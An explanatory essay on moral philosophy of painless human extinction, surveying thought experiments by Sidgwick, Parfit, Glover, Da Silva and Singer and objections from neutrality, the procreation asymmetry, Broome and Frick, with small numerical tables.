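# Would a painless and fulfilling end to humanity be acceptable? The thought experiments and the objections to them

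## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Most writing about human extinction concerns catastrophes such as nuclear war, which would be obviously terrible. A smaller body of moral philosophy concerns extinction without catastrophe. It typically uses the conditional extinction case, a thought experiment about whether the end of humanity would be acceptable without the usual harms, such as pain, coercion or grief.

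In one such case, everyone now alive decides, freely and with no regrets, to have no children. People go on working, making friends and looking after one another. The last generation grows old in comfort, and a little over a century from now the last of them dies peacefully in bed. In other versions the end comes about differently, as in Jonathan Glover's story of a drug that makes people happy and infertile. Would anything about such an ending be objectionable?

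### Why philosophers take the harms away

Many people think extinction would be a special kind of disaster, and the deaths alone do not explain why. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen (2023) observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time, but other people will outlive them. In a real catastrophe, the deaths make it hard to judge whether it matters in itself that others live on, so philosophers need a case with little else to object to. Someone who grants that nobody suffers, grieves or acts under compulsion, and who still thinks the childless end is bad, must be objecting to the absence of future people or of something that only people can keep going.

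Jeff McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, shows how easily a less careful case can mislead. The philosopher Richard Sikora imagined survivors whose lives are barely worth living, and who could bring about a populous and happy world by giving up even that. Humanity dies out unless they do. Readers who think the survivors ought to make the sacrifice may believe that creating happy people is good in general, or only that extinction should be prevented. Many people believe that the threat of extinction can require sacrifices that the mere chance of more happy people cannot, so a reader's judgment about this case doesn't show which belief led to it. Conditional extinction cases keep the extinction and remove as many of the other factors as possible.

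### Going extinct, being extinct, and three verdicts

In *The Bright Side of Extinction* (Truthdig, 2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state afterward in which no humans exist. Torres compares them to dying and being dead. One person might fear only the pain of dying, while another would dread being dead even if dying were painless. Nuclear war and everyone deciding not to have children are very different ways of going extinct, but both lead to a world without humans.

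That state has to be permanent. Torres describes "terminal extinction" in the discussion under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post inviting philosophers to take a survey. In terminal extinction, the human population falls to zero, stays there forever and leaves no successors, though other animals may well live on.

Three separate verdicts are then possible. An outcome is *bad*, as the word is used here, if it is worse than another. For the other outcome, Mogensen imagines a history with the same past in which the cause of extinction never occurs, rather than one in which it strikes a few weeks later. For the childless end, that means a world in which people go on having children. An act is *wrong* if it violates a duty, and a loss is *regrettable* if it is fitting to mourn it.

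Suppose the families of a mountain village all move to the city, one after another. They break no promises and abandon nobody, and the move makes everyone's life better, but the village's songs and dialect die out. A former villager can fittingly mourn them without believing that anyone acted wrongly or that staying would have been better.

People can also judge extinction itself differently from the acts that lead to it. David Benatar, a South African philosopher, thinks a world without humans would be better than this one, but Truthdig reports that the only route to it he accepts is refusing to have children. He thinks killing everyone would be wrong despite the better result. Someone else could think that extinction through childlessness would be far worse than humanity's survival, yet deny that the childless did anything wrong, because they believe nobody has a duty to become a parent.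 Torres has mixed feelings about the outcome itself, finding a universe without laughter, friendship or music "incredibly sad" but taking some comfort in the thought of all the suffering that would never happen.

### Reasons about people and reasons about outcomes

If the childless end is bad, it is hard to say for whom, because the last generation is content and the people who would have come after it never exist. Judging that end therefore depends largely on the difference between person-affecting and impersonal reasons. Person-affecting reasons rest on how an act affects particular people who do or will exist, as when a doctor relieves a patient's pain. Impersonal reasons rest on the value of an outcome or thing even if nobody is better or worse off, as when someone wants the universe to contain more happiness, whoever has it. Derek Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976)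 gives "It is better to do what affects people for the better" as a sample person-affecting principle and "We ought to increase happiness" as an impersonal one.

Impersonal reasons may not be the only ones that count against a painless end. McMahan distinguishes two senses in which an act can be "worse for people". In the narrow sense, an act is worse for people only if someone, now or later, ends up worse off because of it. The childless end leaves no one worse off in this way. In the broad sense, an act is worse for people if a different act would have benefited people more, even if the people it would have benefited never exist. If coming into existence can benefit a person, which many philosophers deny, then having children would have been better for the children, and the childless end is worse for people in the broad sense.

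The best-known impersonal theory is the total view, on which one population is better than another if the sum of its well-being is greater. Ten people at level 5 have a total of 50, while twenty people at level 4 have 80, so the larger group is better. McMahan points out two awkward consequences. It could be better to enlarge a population even if this made everyone worse off, and it would normally be wrong to remain childless. Parfit called the extreme version the "Repugnant Conclusion", in which an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all flourish.

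Henry Sidgwick drew out what such a theory implies about extinction in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907; first published 1874). Sidgwick was a utilitarian, who judged acts by the happiness they produce, and he asked whether an act can be right for one person even if it would be disastrous for everybody to do it. An army marching over a bridge may break it, but it does not follow that a single traveller would tend to. He also gave the example of celibacy. A universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, yet common sense allows anyone to stay celibate, because there is no fear that too many will follow.

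The remark is an early conditional extinction case, though Sidgwick didn't call it that. The crime he describes involves no violence, only people declining to have children, so it can be wrong only because of the happiness that never comes about. An individual's celibacy is excusable because other people continue to have children, and that excuse fails if everyone refuses. Sidgwick's verdict also assumes that human happiness is superior to that of other animals, who would still be there, but later quotations tend to omit this condition.

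A century later Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, and psychologists have since put the comparison to members of the public. If only deaths count, that view is right, because the first war kills 99 times as many people as the second would add. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so the second war would prevent almost all of the history that civilisation could have.

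The childless case stipulates an end without horror. In Parfit's comparison, both wars are horrific, so most of the horror cancels out, and what remains is chiefly the loss of everything that would have come later. Parfit expected two groups to agree with him, though they value different things in that future. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they would think the highest achievements are still to come. Members of this second group can reject the total view altogether and still object to a painless end.

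### Neutrality about new people

The intuition of neutrality conflicts with all this. It holds that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. If a couple decide against a third child who would have been happy, the world is no worse for it. If the same is true of every future child, Sidgwick's greatest crime has no victim, and the absence of future people does not in itself make the world worse.

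Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, defended this position with an imaginary country called Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average goes up, but no existing Fervian is any happier. The king has changed who counts as a Fervian halfway through the argument. According to Narveson, people who recommend having a child because the child would be happy make the same mistake. The parents may gain, but the child does not become happier by being born, since it had no earlier, less happy condition to improve on. For Narveson, population size, apart from its effects on other people, is "purely a matter of taste".

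Narveson (1973), in *Moral problems of population*, put the idea in a sentence that later writers often quote: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Narveson thought this was faithful to the older utilitarians, whose "greatest happiness of the greatest number" was never an instruction to produce the greatest number. John Quiggin, in Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026), likewise thinks utilitarianism went wrong when Sidgwick made its aim the greatest amount of happiness on the whole. Others do not share the intuition. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, writes that creating someone who will have a wonderful life does something very significant and worthwhile for that person.

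Few people are neutral about creating a miserable life. The procreation asymmetry, which McMahan named "the Asymmetry", is the claim that a future life's misery is a reason not to create it, but its happiness is no reason to create it. On this view, parents who know that a child would live in constant pain have a reason not to conceive. If they know the child would thrive, the child's welfare gives them no reason either way. Narveson explains the difference by arguing that a duty not to inflict misery can be broken only if someone is made miserable. The parents of the miserable child have created such a person, but a couple who stay childless have created nobody they could fail to make happy.

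McMahan objects that if being conceived can neither benefit nor harm anyone, as Narveson also maintains, then it does not harm the miserable child, and the theory no longer supports the half of the asymmetry that gives us a reason not to conceive that child. Narveson could repair the theory by allowing that conception can harm and by counting only complaints from people who will exist, which would include the miserable child but not a happy child who is never conceived. But Narveson would then have to give up the claim that existence is neither a harm nor a benefit.

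A person who accepts the asymmetry might seem to have to welcome a painless end. Nils Holtug argued that some of the billions of people still to come would surely be miserable, and that their misery would count against continuing while everyone else's happiness would not count in favor of it. Mogensen replies that this conclusion doesn't follow, and uses examples with small populations to show why. The numbers in these examples stand for lifetime well-being, and a life above zero is worth living.

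| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

By neutrality, adding nobody is not better than adding two people with modest lives, since both lives are worth living. The last outcome is plausibly better than the middle one, because the same people exist and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. Adding nobody therefore cannot be better than the last outcome, even though Beom-seok's life in it is not worth living. So adding a mixture of good and bad lives need not make the world worse.

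This works only if "neutral" means something looser than "equally good". Suppose that leaving Beom-seok out were exactly as good as adding him at 5, and also exactly as good as adding him at 6. The two additions would then be equally good, although one is better for Beom-seok and worse for nobody. A neutral addition must therefore be neither better nor worse than leaving the person out, nor equally good. When two outcomes compare in this loose way, adding something good or bad to one of them may not change how they compare. Mogensen concedes that someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore have trouble showing that survival is better, even if the future would be happy and contain other things of value, such as art.

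### Torres's three groups of positions

Torres sorts positions on extinction by what they imply about the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent end would be very bad, so the groups disagree most about a painless one.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. If everyone freely chooses not to have children and nobody suffers as a result, nothing bad has happened, because the choice is unobjectionable when one couple makes it and extinction is just the result of enough people making it. Torres holds a qualified version of this view, and Narveson's position is also an equivalence view. Painless killing is harder for equivalence theorists to judge because it cuts lives short, so their answer depends on whether a death that nobody feels can harm the person who dies.

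Further-loss theorists count being extinct as a second source of badness. They think a peaceful end would still be very bad, and perhaps not much better than a violent one, because many of them think the loss of the future would be far greater than anything people could suffer as humanity ends. Sidgwick is a further-loss theorist, as are both groups whose agreement Parfit expected.

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue existing. Most of them abhor killing, and they recommend something close to a painless end in which people stop having children. Besides Benatar, Truthdig mentions Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose reasons are environmental. Commenting on one of the survey's questions, a reader of Daily Nous pointed out that "better" is a weaker word than "good". A world without humans could be better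 than a world with them and still be bad.

A theory of value does not always settle which group a person belongs to. On the total view, a painless end is bad if future lives would contain more happiness than misery, and good if they would contain less. If they would contain less, Sidgwick's principle would count in favour of the universal refusal to have children that he called a crime. Parfit returned to the question of how good the future would be in 2011 and leaned towards optimism, but Mogensen notes that Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

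## Glover's drug that brings happiness and infertility

In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that makes people infertile but so happy that they do not mind being childless. He asked whether it would be wrong for everyone now alive to take it, knowing that they would be the last generation. The drug benefits everyone alive, whereas people who simply decide not to have children may gain little from that choice. Anyone who objects to taking the drug therefore has to think that the absence of future generations outweighs this benefit.

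The infertility ends humanity without killing anyone or cutting any life short. Everyone takes the drug, so no fertile minority remains to have children. The happiness removes the grief of people who wanted children, and it also answers a worry about any last generation. People rely on their successors to finish their projects, keep up their culture and remember them, and McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, argues that much of what they do would lose its meaning if they expected to be the last. The people in Glover's example are happy anyway, though their drugged contentment may not amount to a fulfilled life.

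In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Melinda Roberts (2025) finds it hard to see how everyone could be clearly better off in a world where nobody can enjoy a baby, their own or anyone else's, and harder still to believe that a pill can supply well-being. Roberts accepts the thought experiment's stipulations anyway, to see what follows from them.

Glover admitted to having no argument that would move someone indifferent to humanity's end. But Glover thought that ending the human race would be about as bad as any act could be, because it is good in itself that there should be at least some people in the future with worthwhile lives. Someone with this view could think it enormously important that somebody is alive in the year 3000 without minding whether the population is then five billion or ten billion.

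### The Argument from Additional Lives

A more ambitious case against the drug counts every life. Johann Frick set it out in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) as the Argument from Additional Lives, though Frick thinks the real reason for humanity to survive lies elsewhere. In outline, it runs:

1. Other things being equal, we have a moral reason to increase the number of happy lives that are ever lived.
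2. If humanity survives, more happy lives will be lived than if it dies out.
3. So, other things being equal, we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

Nearly all the controversy is about the first premise. The second is a forecast, and in a thought experiment the reader can stipulate that it is true.

Gregory Kavka's example of the planets supports it. He compared a universe containing one planet of happy people with another containing two such planets, and judged the second to be better. If the planets never come into contact, the extra planet doesn't benefit the people on the first, so only the lives of its own inhabitants could make the second universe better.

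Kavka also held that people ought not to add to the population if they would then be unable to do as well as they otherwise could by those already alive. He compared creating people to making promises, since someone who has already made one promise and can keep only one should not make another. McMahan noted in 1981 that the two claims fit together badly, because a person who sees value in extra happy people has a reason to create them, while nobody has a comparable reason to make extra promises. The claims conflict in the case of Glover's drug, where people who refuse it give up some of their own happiness to have children. This is wrong if creating people is like making promises, but if a second happy planet has value, there is a reason to do it.

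Resting the case against extinction on numbers has another difficulty. Suppose humanity could occupy either one planet for two generations or two planets for one generation before dying out. Both histories contain the same number of happy lives, so the Argument from Additional Lives gives no reason to prefer the first. A reader who prefers it anyway must value something besides the number of lives, which is compatible with Glover's "at least some".

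McMahan has a stronger defence of the first premise. It starts from the half of the procreation asymmetry that almost everyone accepts, which is that it is wrong to create a wretched life. McMahan thinks the best explanation of why this is wrong is that it would be bad for the person who has to live that life. If coming into existence can harm that person, then it must benefit someone whose life is good. And if there is a moral reason to benefit people, then there is a moral reason to create people who would have good lives.

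An opponent could deny that there is any moral reason to benefit people, as opposed to not harming them. Then nobody would do wrong by letting the quality of life collapse, even if they could prevent it with little sacrifice, provided that people lost only happiness and did not suffer. An opponent could also say that we are responsible for what we do but not for what we fail to do, which would excuse anyone who stood by while another person came to harm. McMahan rejects both replies as too extreme. He finds the "Complainant Requirement" more plausible. Under this rule, which could have repaired Narveson's theory, only the complaints of people who do or will exist can make an act wrong. If everyone takes Glover's drug, the only people who exist afterwards are those it makes happier, and none of them has a complaint.

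McMahan's cold-war example shows the trouble with requiring a complainant. If the Soviet Union came to dominate the world, different couples would meet and children would be conceived at different times, so eventually everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. As long as their lives were worth living, Soviet rule would not be worse for any of them. A different version of Glover's drug could leave people fertile but halve the well-being of everyone born later, while also changing the timing of every conception so that different people were born. No one could complain about that drug either. Anyone who still thinks it would be wrong to take it needs a reason that does not depend on complainants, and that reason may also count against the infertility drug.

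Roberts answers a later version of McMahan's argument from the wretched child. Roberts grants that people who never exist can matter morally, but holds that some of their losses do not. Under Roberts's "loss distinction thesis", a person's loss counts against a possible future only if that person exists in it. So the wretched child's suffering counts but the happy child's loss does not, because the happy child misses out only in a future where it never exists.

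Roberts does not offer this as a proof, but argues that McMahan cannot get from "possible people matter" to "extinction is bad" without first showing that the thesis is false, which is what they dispute. It seems fair to ask this of McMahan, but Roberts also has to defend the thesis. Roberts does so by arguing that it fits the common belief that nobody has to have children but that those who do should make their children's lives go well. People who find extinction terrible may be less sure of that belief when everyone chooses not to have children.

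### The verdicts in numbers

Roberts also assigns numbers to the case, which Glover did not. Without the drug, each person now alive has a lifetime well-being of 8 and each later person has 10. With it, everyone now alive has 10 and nobody follows. Adding these figures together treats the drug's gain of 2 as worth exactly a fifth of a later person's whole life, which requires more than a ranking of lives from worse to better.

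The totals below assume that all generations are the same size, and they leave out past people. They are per person now alive, so one later generation at 10 per person adds 10.

| Later generations | Total without the drug | Total with it | Average without the drug | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 108 | 10 | 9.82 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,008 | 10 | 9.98 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,008 | 10 | 9.998 | 10 |

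On the total view, refusing the drug is better even if only one more generation would follow, and each further generation widens the gap by 10. With one later generation, refusing would still be better if it left the living with lives barely worth living. With two, it would be better even if it left the living at −9, since −9 plus 20 is more than 10. Roberts finds this implication of a strong aversion to extinction troubling: if humanity's end is the worst of outcomes, preventing it seems to be worth making existing people much worse off.

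On the average view, which ranks outcomes by well-being per person, taking the drug is always better with these numbers. The generation that refuses it has only 8, which keeps the average below 10, though by less as more people follow. But if later people had 11 instead of 10, the outcomes would tie with two later generations, and refusing would be better with three or more. Including past people can also reverse the result, so whether people today should take the drug could depend on how well people lived in antiquity. For example, with ten earlier generations at level 4, the average is about 4.5 if the current generation takes the drug and 4.8 if it refuses and one more generation follows.

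Person-affecting views differ on the drug depending on whether they use "worse for people" in the narrow or the broad sense. In the narrow sense, taking the drug is better by 2 for everyone alive and worse for nobody, however many generations would otherwise have followed. In the broad sense, if existence can be a benefit, taking the drug is worse for people, because refusing it would benefit every later person by 10 and leave each living person worse off by only 2.

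Parfit described a compromise, the Two-Tier View, which gives more weight to what is worse for particular people but some weight to other losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a later person's well-being counts for one per cent as much as a living person's. One further generation then adds only 0.1, compared with the 2 that the living would give up by refusing the drug. The totals are equal at twenty generations, and refusing is better from the twenty-first. Even a very small weight for possible people therefore makes refusing better if the future is long enough.

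Roberts complains that defenders of this compromise seldom say what the weight should be, and suspects that no weight would work. If someone could save a bobcat kitten from a horrible fate, abandoning it would not become permissible because twenty or even forty happy kittens came into existence instead. That seems right, but the kitten faces misery, while people who refuse Glover's drug only miss an improvement to lives that are already good. Someone could hold that no number of new lives justifies abandoning the kitten and still be willing to give up the drug's extra happiness so that new people can exist.

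### How large a gain could make up for the lost future

A gain of 2 is small. In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Michael Da Silva (2015) asks what would happen if the gain were enormous. Da Silva thinks extinction is bad only because it harms living people and prevents good lives from being lived. Both are losses of well-being, so a large enough gain for the living could offset them.

Da Silva first denies that extinction is bad in itself, because almost anyone would choose it over a million years of lives not worth living. That preference doesn't prove the claim, since something bad in itself can still be the lesser of two evils, as an amputation is when the alternative is death. But the offsetting argument doesn't depend on the claim. It requires only that whatever is lost can be weighed against gains to the living.

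Da Silva's argument uses a more powerful version of Glover's drug. A travelling salesman from another galaxy offers a pill that would raise everyone alive to the highest possible level of flourishing but make them infertile. He will supply it only if everyone agrees, and he will never repeat the offer. Everyone agrees, and the last of them die together, in comfort, without watching their families suffer. Da Silva calls this the Highest High, and thinks it would be the better history if the pill were powerful enough and humanity would otherwise last only a few hundred more years.

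Larry Temkin had already considered a pill that gives everyone 120 wonderful years but leads to human extinction. He thought taking it would be terrible, even if it were better for each person who took it. Da Silva suspects that readers who agree with Temkin would change their minds if the benefit were large enough.

In Roberts's example, refusing the pill leaves the living with a wellbeing of 8 and every later generation with 10. On the total view, taking it is better only if it raises each living person's wellbeing above 8 + 10*n*, where *n* is the number of generations lost. In the next table, a new generation is born every 25 years.

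| Length of the lost future | Generations lost | Level the pill must exceed | Compared with the present level of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 4 | 48 | 6 times |
| 1,000 years | 40 | 408 | 51 times |
| 1 million years | 40,000 | 400,008 | about 50,000 times |
| 1 billion years | 40 million | 400,000,008 | about 50 million times |

Da Silva imagines a bliss "much greater than the cumulative well-being of hundreds of persons" living long lives at the present level. If this bliss equals five hundred lives with a well-being of 8 each, or 4,000 in all, it would make up for 399 lost generations, or roughly ten thousand years. That is very long compared with recorded history, but it is one per cent of a million years.

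Da Silva accepts much of this, granting that human bodies and minds probably limit any gain in well-being to less than would offset the loss of millions of years. Da Silva also concedes that if there is any cap on well-being, a long enough future makes it right to refuse the pill. These concessions are consistent with the claim that, for a future of any fixed length, some gain would be large enough to outweigh its loss. That claim is all Da Silva needs to show that extinction is not *necessarily* the worse outcome. But it does little to help someone deciding about a pill with known effects, because a person's capacity for happiness seems much more limited than the time humanity might have. On the total view, then, the argument fails for a very long future unless well-being can rise far higher than anyone has reason to expect.

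Someone might object that a being with fifty thousand times our well-being would not be human, so taking the pill would itself end humanity. Da Silva replies that people a million years from now would hardly be recognisable as human either. This is a fair answer, but the pill would still have to provide the same gain in well-being.

The average view is much more favourable to da Silva's argument. If later people would have 10, the pill need only raise the living to 10, whether the lost future is a century or a billion years. If later people would have 20, the pill must raise the living above 14 when one generation is lost, and this threshold rises towards 20 as the future lengthens but never passes it. The Highest High is by definition the highest level possible, so no later generation could raise the average above it. Da Silva's argument therefore holds for a future of any length, but only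 because the average view gives no weight to the number of good lives. Someone who thinks that losing a billion years of flourishing matters greatly will take this result as a reason to reject the average view.

Da Silva says little about perfectionism, the view that what matters most is a high quality of life or the full realisation of human potential. A perfectionist who cares only about the highest peak that anyone reaches might prefer that humanity flourish as much as possible now, even if later generations never exist, because the pill would take people there at once and more centuries could not improve on it. A perfectionist who values each further discovery or work of art would not share this preference, because those accumulate over time, much as happiness does on the total view. Parfit's second group, who prized the sciences, the arts and progress towards justice, could hold either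 version.

Da Silva's other reply to the very long future draws on the Repugnant Conclusion. Everyone in the huge population it describes has a life worth living, so we may be repelled by how far their welfare falls below that of the smaller, happier group. If so, a million years of people with welfare at 10 may also seem repugnant compared with a generation at 400,000. Da Silva doubts that this explanation is right but thinks that anyone who would refuse the pill needs to give a better one.

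Lives barely worth living may be poor lives, whatever we compare them with. A better alternative is therefore to suppose that a new life improves the world only by the amount by which it exceeds a decent level of, say, 5. No number of lives at 1 could then outweigh a smaller population that flourishes, but each later person at 10 would still add 5. The pill would have to provide more than 8 + 5*n*. For a million years that is 200,008, which is about half the earlier figure but no more plausible.

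Da Silva also notes that many people do not think the death of the last human being would be worse than the death just before it, although only the last one leaves the world without humans. He infers that extinction is sometimes no worse than the alternative. But once everyone has taken the pill, no more children can be born, so the loss of all later generations is already certain. The last death takes away only one person's remaining years, and it would be no worse than the others even if that earlier loss had been the greatest disaster in history.

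One of Da Silva's own variations counts against taking Glover's drug. In the "Weak Batch" case, the salesman offers a diluted pill that raises everyone now alive to the level of the best life anyone currently leads. A later visit from him could bring a future generation to the Highest High, but the diluted pill causes infertility, so that generation would never exist. Da Silva thinks humanity should refuse the pill, because the current generation has no special standing and the history of the world would be worse if it gave up that later chance for its own benefit. With Roberts's numbers, Glover's drug is also a weak batch, since it raises the people now alive only to the level that later people would have reached without it.

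Da Silva's argument shows at most that a large enough gain in happiness could outweigh the loss of the future. Da Silva allows that if people could make the pill themselves, they should wait to see whether scientists could remove the side effect before taking it. But the salesman visits only once, so people can't have the happiness without the extinction. On the total view, a pill that gave the same happiness but left people fertile would be better, however great that happiness, provided later generations would have good lives.

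## Singer's last generation that parties its way out

The Australian utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer described his version of the painless end in the New York Times on 6 June 2010. Everyone now alive agrees to be sterilised. Since nobody will come after them, they have no reason to save fuel or forests, and they can enjoy themselves until the last of them dies. They also no longer feel guilty about what they are doing to future generations. Christianity Today's *Peter Singer’s Swan Song* (2010) highlighted his question to readers: "Why don't we make ourselves the last generation on earth?"

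Glover's drug causes infertility as a side effect, so people could wish for a drug that gave the same happiness without it. Singer's partygoers can't wish for anything similar, because their guilt and sacrifices disappear only if there will be no later people. The benefit is also modest, since people who already ignore the future would hardly notice it, and people who had hoped for children would have to give up that hope.

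Singer's essay discussed Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been* and alarmed religious and conservative commentators. Smith (2010), in *Princeton Philosopher*, complained that Singer wrote about Benatar "in glowing terms". But Singer rejected the idea that we should party our way to extinction. First Things' *Peter Singer*, another hostile commentary, quotes Singer's conclusion: "I do think it would be wrong to choose the non-sentient universe." Singer thought life is worth living for most people. Even if it is not yet, Singer was optimistic that humans who survived another century or two would learn from their mistakes and suffer far less.

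Animals would still be alive after the party, so the universe would not quite be without sentient beings, and a full comparison would have to include the animals' lives too. Singer's reason also concerns how good future lives would be, which does not address the main defence of the party, that nobody will be there to miss those lives.

### Better for us and worse for nobody

The defence has three steps:

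1. Ending humanity this way would make everyone now alive better off.
2. It would make nobody else worse off, because there would be nobody else.
3. A change that is better for some people and worse for nobody is a change for the better.

The first step is part of the story, so a reader can grant it. BMJ's *A world without us* (2021) supports the second by asking for whom the absence of human beings could be bad. Events that people never experience can harm them. A slander, for example, can damage the interests of someone who never hears of it. But people who never exist have no interests to damage.

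The third step seems plausible in everyday cases where the same people will exist either way. If a village digs a cleaner well at nobody's expense, for example, things have improved. The party is different because it changes who will ever exist.

The blog post *against person affecting views* (2009) compares two worlds of this kind. In one, the whole population becomes sterile, most people are fairly unhappy about it, and humanity dies out. In the other, the living suffer a hardship that lowers their welfare by the same amount, but their descendants have blissful lives. The post treats the second world as obviously better, although nobody in the first would have been better off in it. If each living person in the first world also had one extra pleasant afternoon, step 3 would make it the better world, which is hard to believe. Narveson could believe it, though, so the example is unlikely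 to persuade anyone who shares his view.

Cases in which one person would exist instead of another are harder for a defender of step 3. Singer (2011) borrows one from Parfit in *Taking Life*, an extract from the textbook *Practical Ethics*. A pregnant woman can take a harmless pill to cure a defect in the fetus that would make her child's life noticeably worse, though still worth living. Another woman can avoid the same defect by waiting three months to conceive. If neither does so, both seem to have acted wrongly, and equally so. Yet only the pregnant woman has made her child worse off, because the other woman would have had a different child if she had waited.

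Singer uses the same reasoning about climate change. Suppose rich countries keep burning cheap fuel. This is pleasant for people alive now and their grandchildren, but it makes life much worse, though still worth living, for several centuries afterwards. As in McMahan's example of Soviet rule, the people of those centuries would not otherwise have existed, so nobody is worse off. Singer thinks burning the fuel would still be wrong, and that we can explain why only by considering the better lives other people would have had. If he is right, step 3 is false, because burning the fuel is also better for us and worse for nobody.

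Rejecting step 3 removes a defence of the party, but it does not show that the party is wrong. The philosopher Leslie Francis, in a response published with Singer's chapter, doubts that the value of bringing extra people into existence can explain what is wrong with burning the fuel. Francis objects instead that the people who do exist later will not live very well. This objection does not apply to the party, because nobody is left to live in the ruined world. Someone could consistently think that later generations, if there are any, should have the best lives possible, and see nothing wrong with there being none.

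### Singer's two kinds of value

Singer has some sympathy with that position and offers a model that would support it. People do not make themselves thirsty just because they have plenty of water. In the model, a new desire counts as a debit, and satisfying the desire only cancels it. Creating a child whose desires will be satisfied is then neutral, while creating a miserable child leaves debits that nobody can cancel. The model therefore implies both halves of the procreation asymmetry.

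The debt model also implies more than Singer wants to accept. Everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so on this model alone even the best life leaves a small debt, and it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. The partygoers would then be making the world better by being the last generation.

Singer therefore adds a second kind of value, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. He imagines a Nonsentient Universe, where nothing ever feels anything, and a Peopled Universe of several billion people. These people have love, friendship, children and meaningful work, and produce music and literature as good as Mozart's and Shakespeare's, but they are mortal and do not get everything they want. Singer finds it obvious that the Peopled Universe is better. Since satisfying a desire can at best bring its net value to zero, the difference must come from the value of certain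 kinds of conscious life. This might be the value of pleasure alone, or of love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty as well. Singer objects on this basis to the option that *Practical Ethics* calls "Party & Go".

Singer admits that it is hard to find an argument that would persuade someone who denies this. A utilitarian who cares only about preferences could call the two universes equally good and attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to reproduce. Another respondent to the chapter denies that any value is independent of preferences, and thinks people who prefer an empty universe just have weird tastes.

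Singer's judgment about the two universes, even if right, is not enough to support his verdict on the party, because the Peopled Universe is not our universe, and he allows that ours may contain more misery than happiness. The 2010 verdict therefore also depends on the forecast that life is good for most people or soon will be. Singer also concedes that a theory with two kinds of value offers no obvious way to resolve conflicts between them. The party creates such a conflict, because everyone alive prefers it but it prevents all the future lives that would have had the other kind of value. Singer sides with the future lives, but the theory does not settle how much the living would have to gain for the party to be acceptable.

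### Broome's objection that neutrality is greedy

Defenders of the party might do better to rely on the intuition of neutrality, according to which the missing lives make the world neither better nor worse. The British philosopher John Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy", as three small populations can illustrate. Each number is a person's lifetime well-being, and a dash means the person never exists.

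| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | – |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

B adds a person with a life worth living to A and changes nothing else, so by neutrality A is not better than B. C is better than B, because the same four people exist in both and the fourth gains 3 while the third loses only 1. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so A is not better than C either, as in Mogensen's example.

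Yet C differs from A in only two ways. It contains an extra person, which is neutral, and it leaves the third person worse off, which is bad. Together, these changes should make C worse than A, but C is not worse, so the neutral change has cancelled out the bad one. On a larger scale, neutrality could keep us from saying that a war that killed millions and led to a baby boom was worse than peace.

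The same numbers can represent a very small version of Singer's party. Let A be the party, and let C be a future in which the third person gives up a little to have a child. The party is better for the third person and worse for nobody, so by step 3 it is the better outcome. But neutrality implies, as just shown, that A is not better than C. Neutrality can cancel the partygoers' gain just as it can cancel a loss. A defender who accepts that C is better than B can therefore use step 3 or neutrality, but not both, and neutrality supports at most the claim that the party is not worse.

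Roberts avoids this result by restricting neutrality. In her version, creating a happy person makes things neither better nor worse as long as no available outcome is better for that person. If C is available, B doesn't meet this condition, because the fourth person has 1 in B and could have had 4 in C. Neutrality then doesn't apply to A and B, so A can be better than C and C better than B without contradiction.

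The problem is that the ranking of A and B seems to depend on whether C is available. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Existence Puzzles*, a review of Roberts's 2024 book, describes an assumption that would solve this. Roberts holds that if people in one future could have brought about another, that fact is essential to the future they are in. A version of B in which the fourth person could have had 4 is then a different outcome from a version in which that person could have had at most 1, and the two versions can rank differently against A.

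### Frick's conditional value of well-being

Johann Frick also replies to Broome, arguing that well-being matters on condition that someone exists to have it. Kavka's comparison with promises fits this view, since people have a reason to keep their promises but none to make extra ones. Likewise, people have a reason to make a child's life go well if the child is going to exist, but if no child ever exists, there is no child they have failed.

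This also explains the case of the miserable child. Someone who creates that child is like someone who makes a promise they know they will break. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, quotes Frick's view that the reasons against creating miserable lives "seem just as weighty" as those against making existing lives miserable.

With the conditional view, Frick can say that C is worse than A. The three people who exist in both outcomes have a total well-being of 10 in A and only 9 in C, and the fourth person's well-being doesn't count in favour of C because their absence from A is no defect in A. Their well-being does count when C is compared with B, because they exist in both and do much better in C, so C is still better than B.

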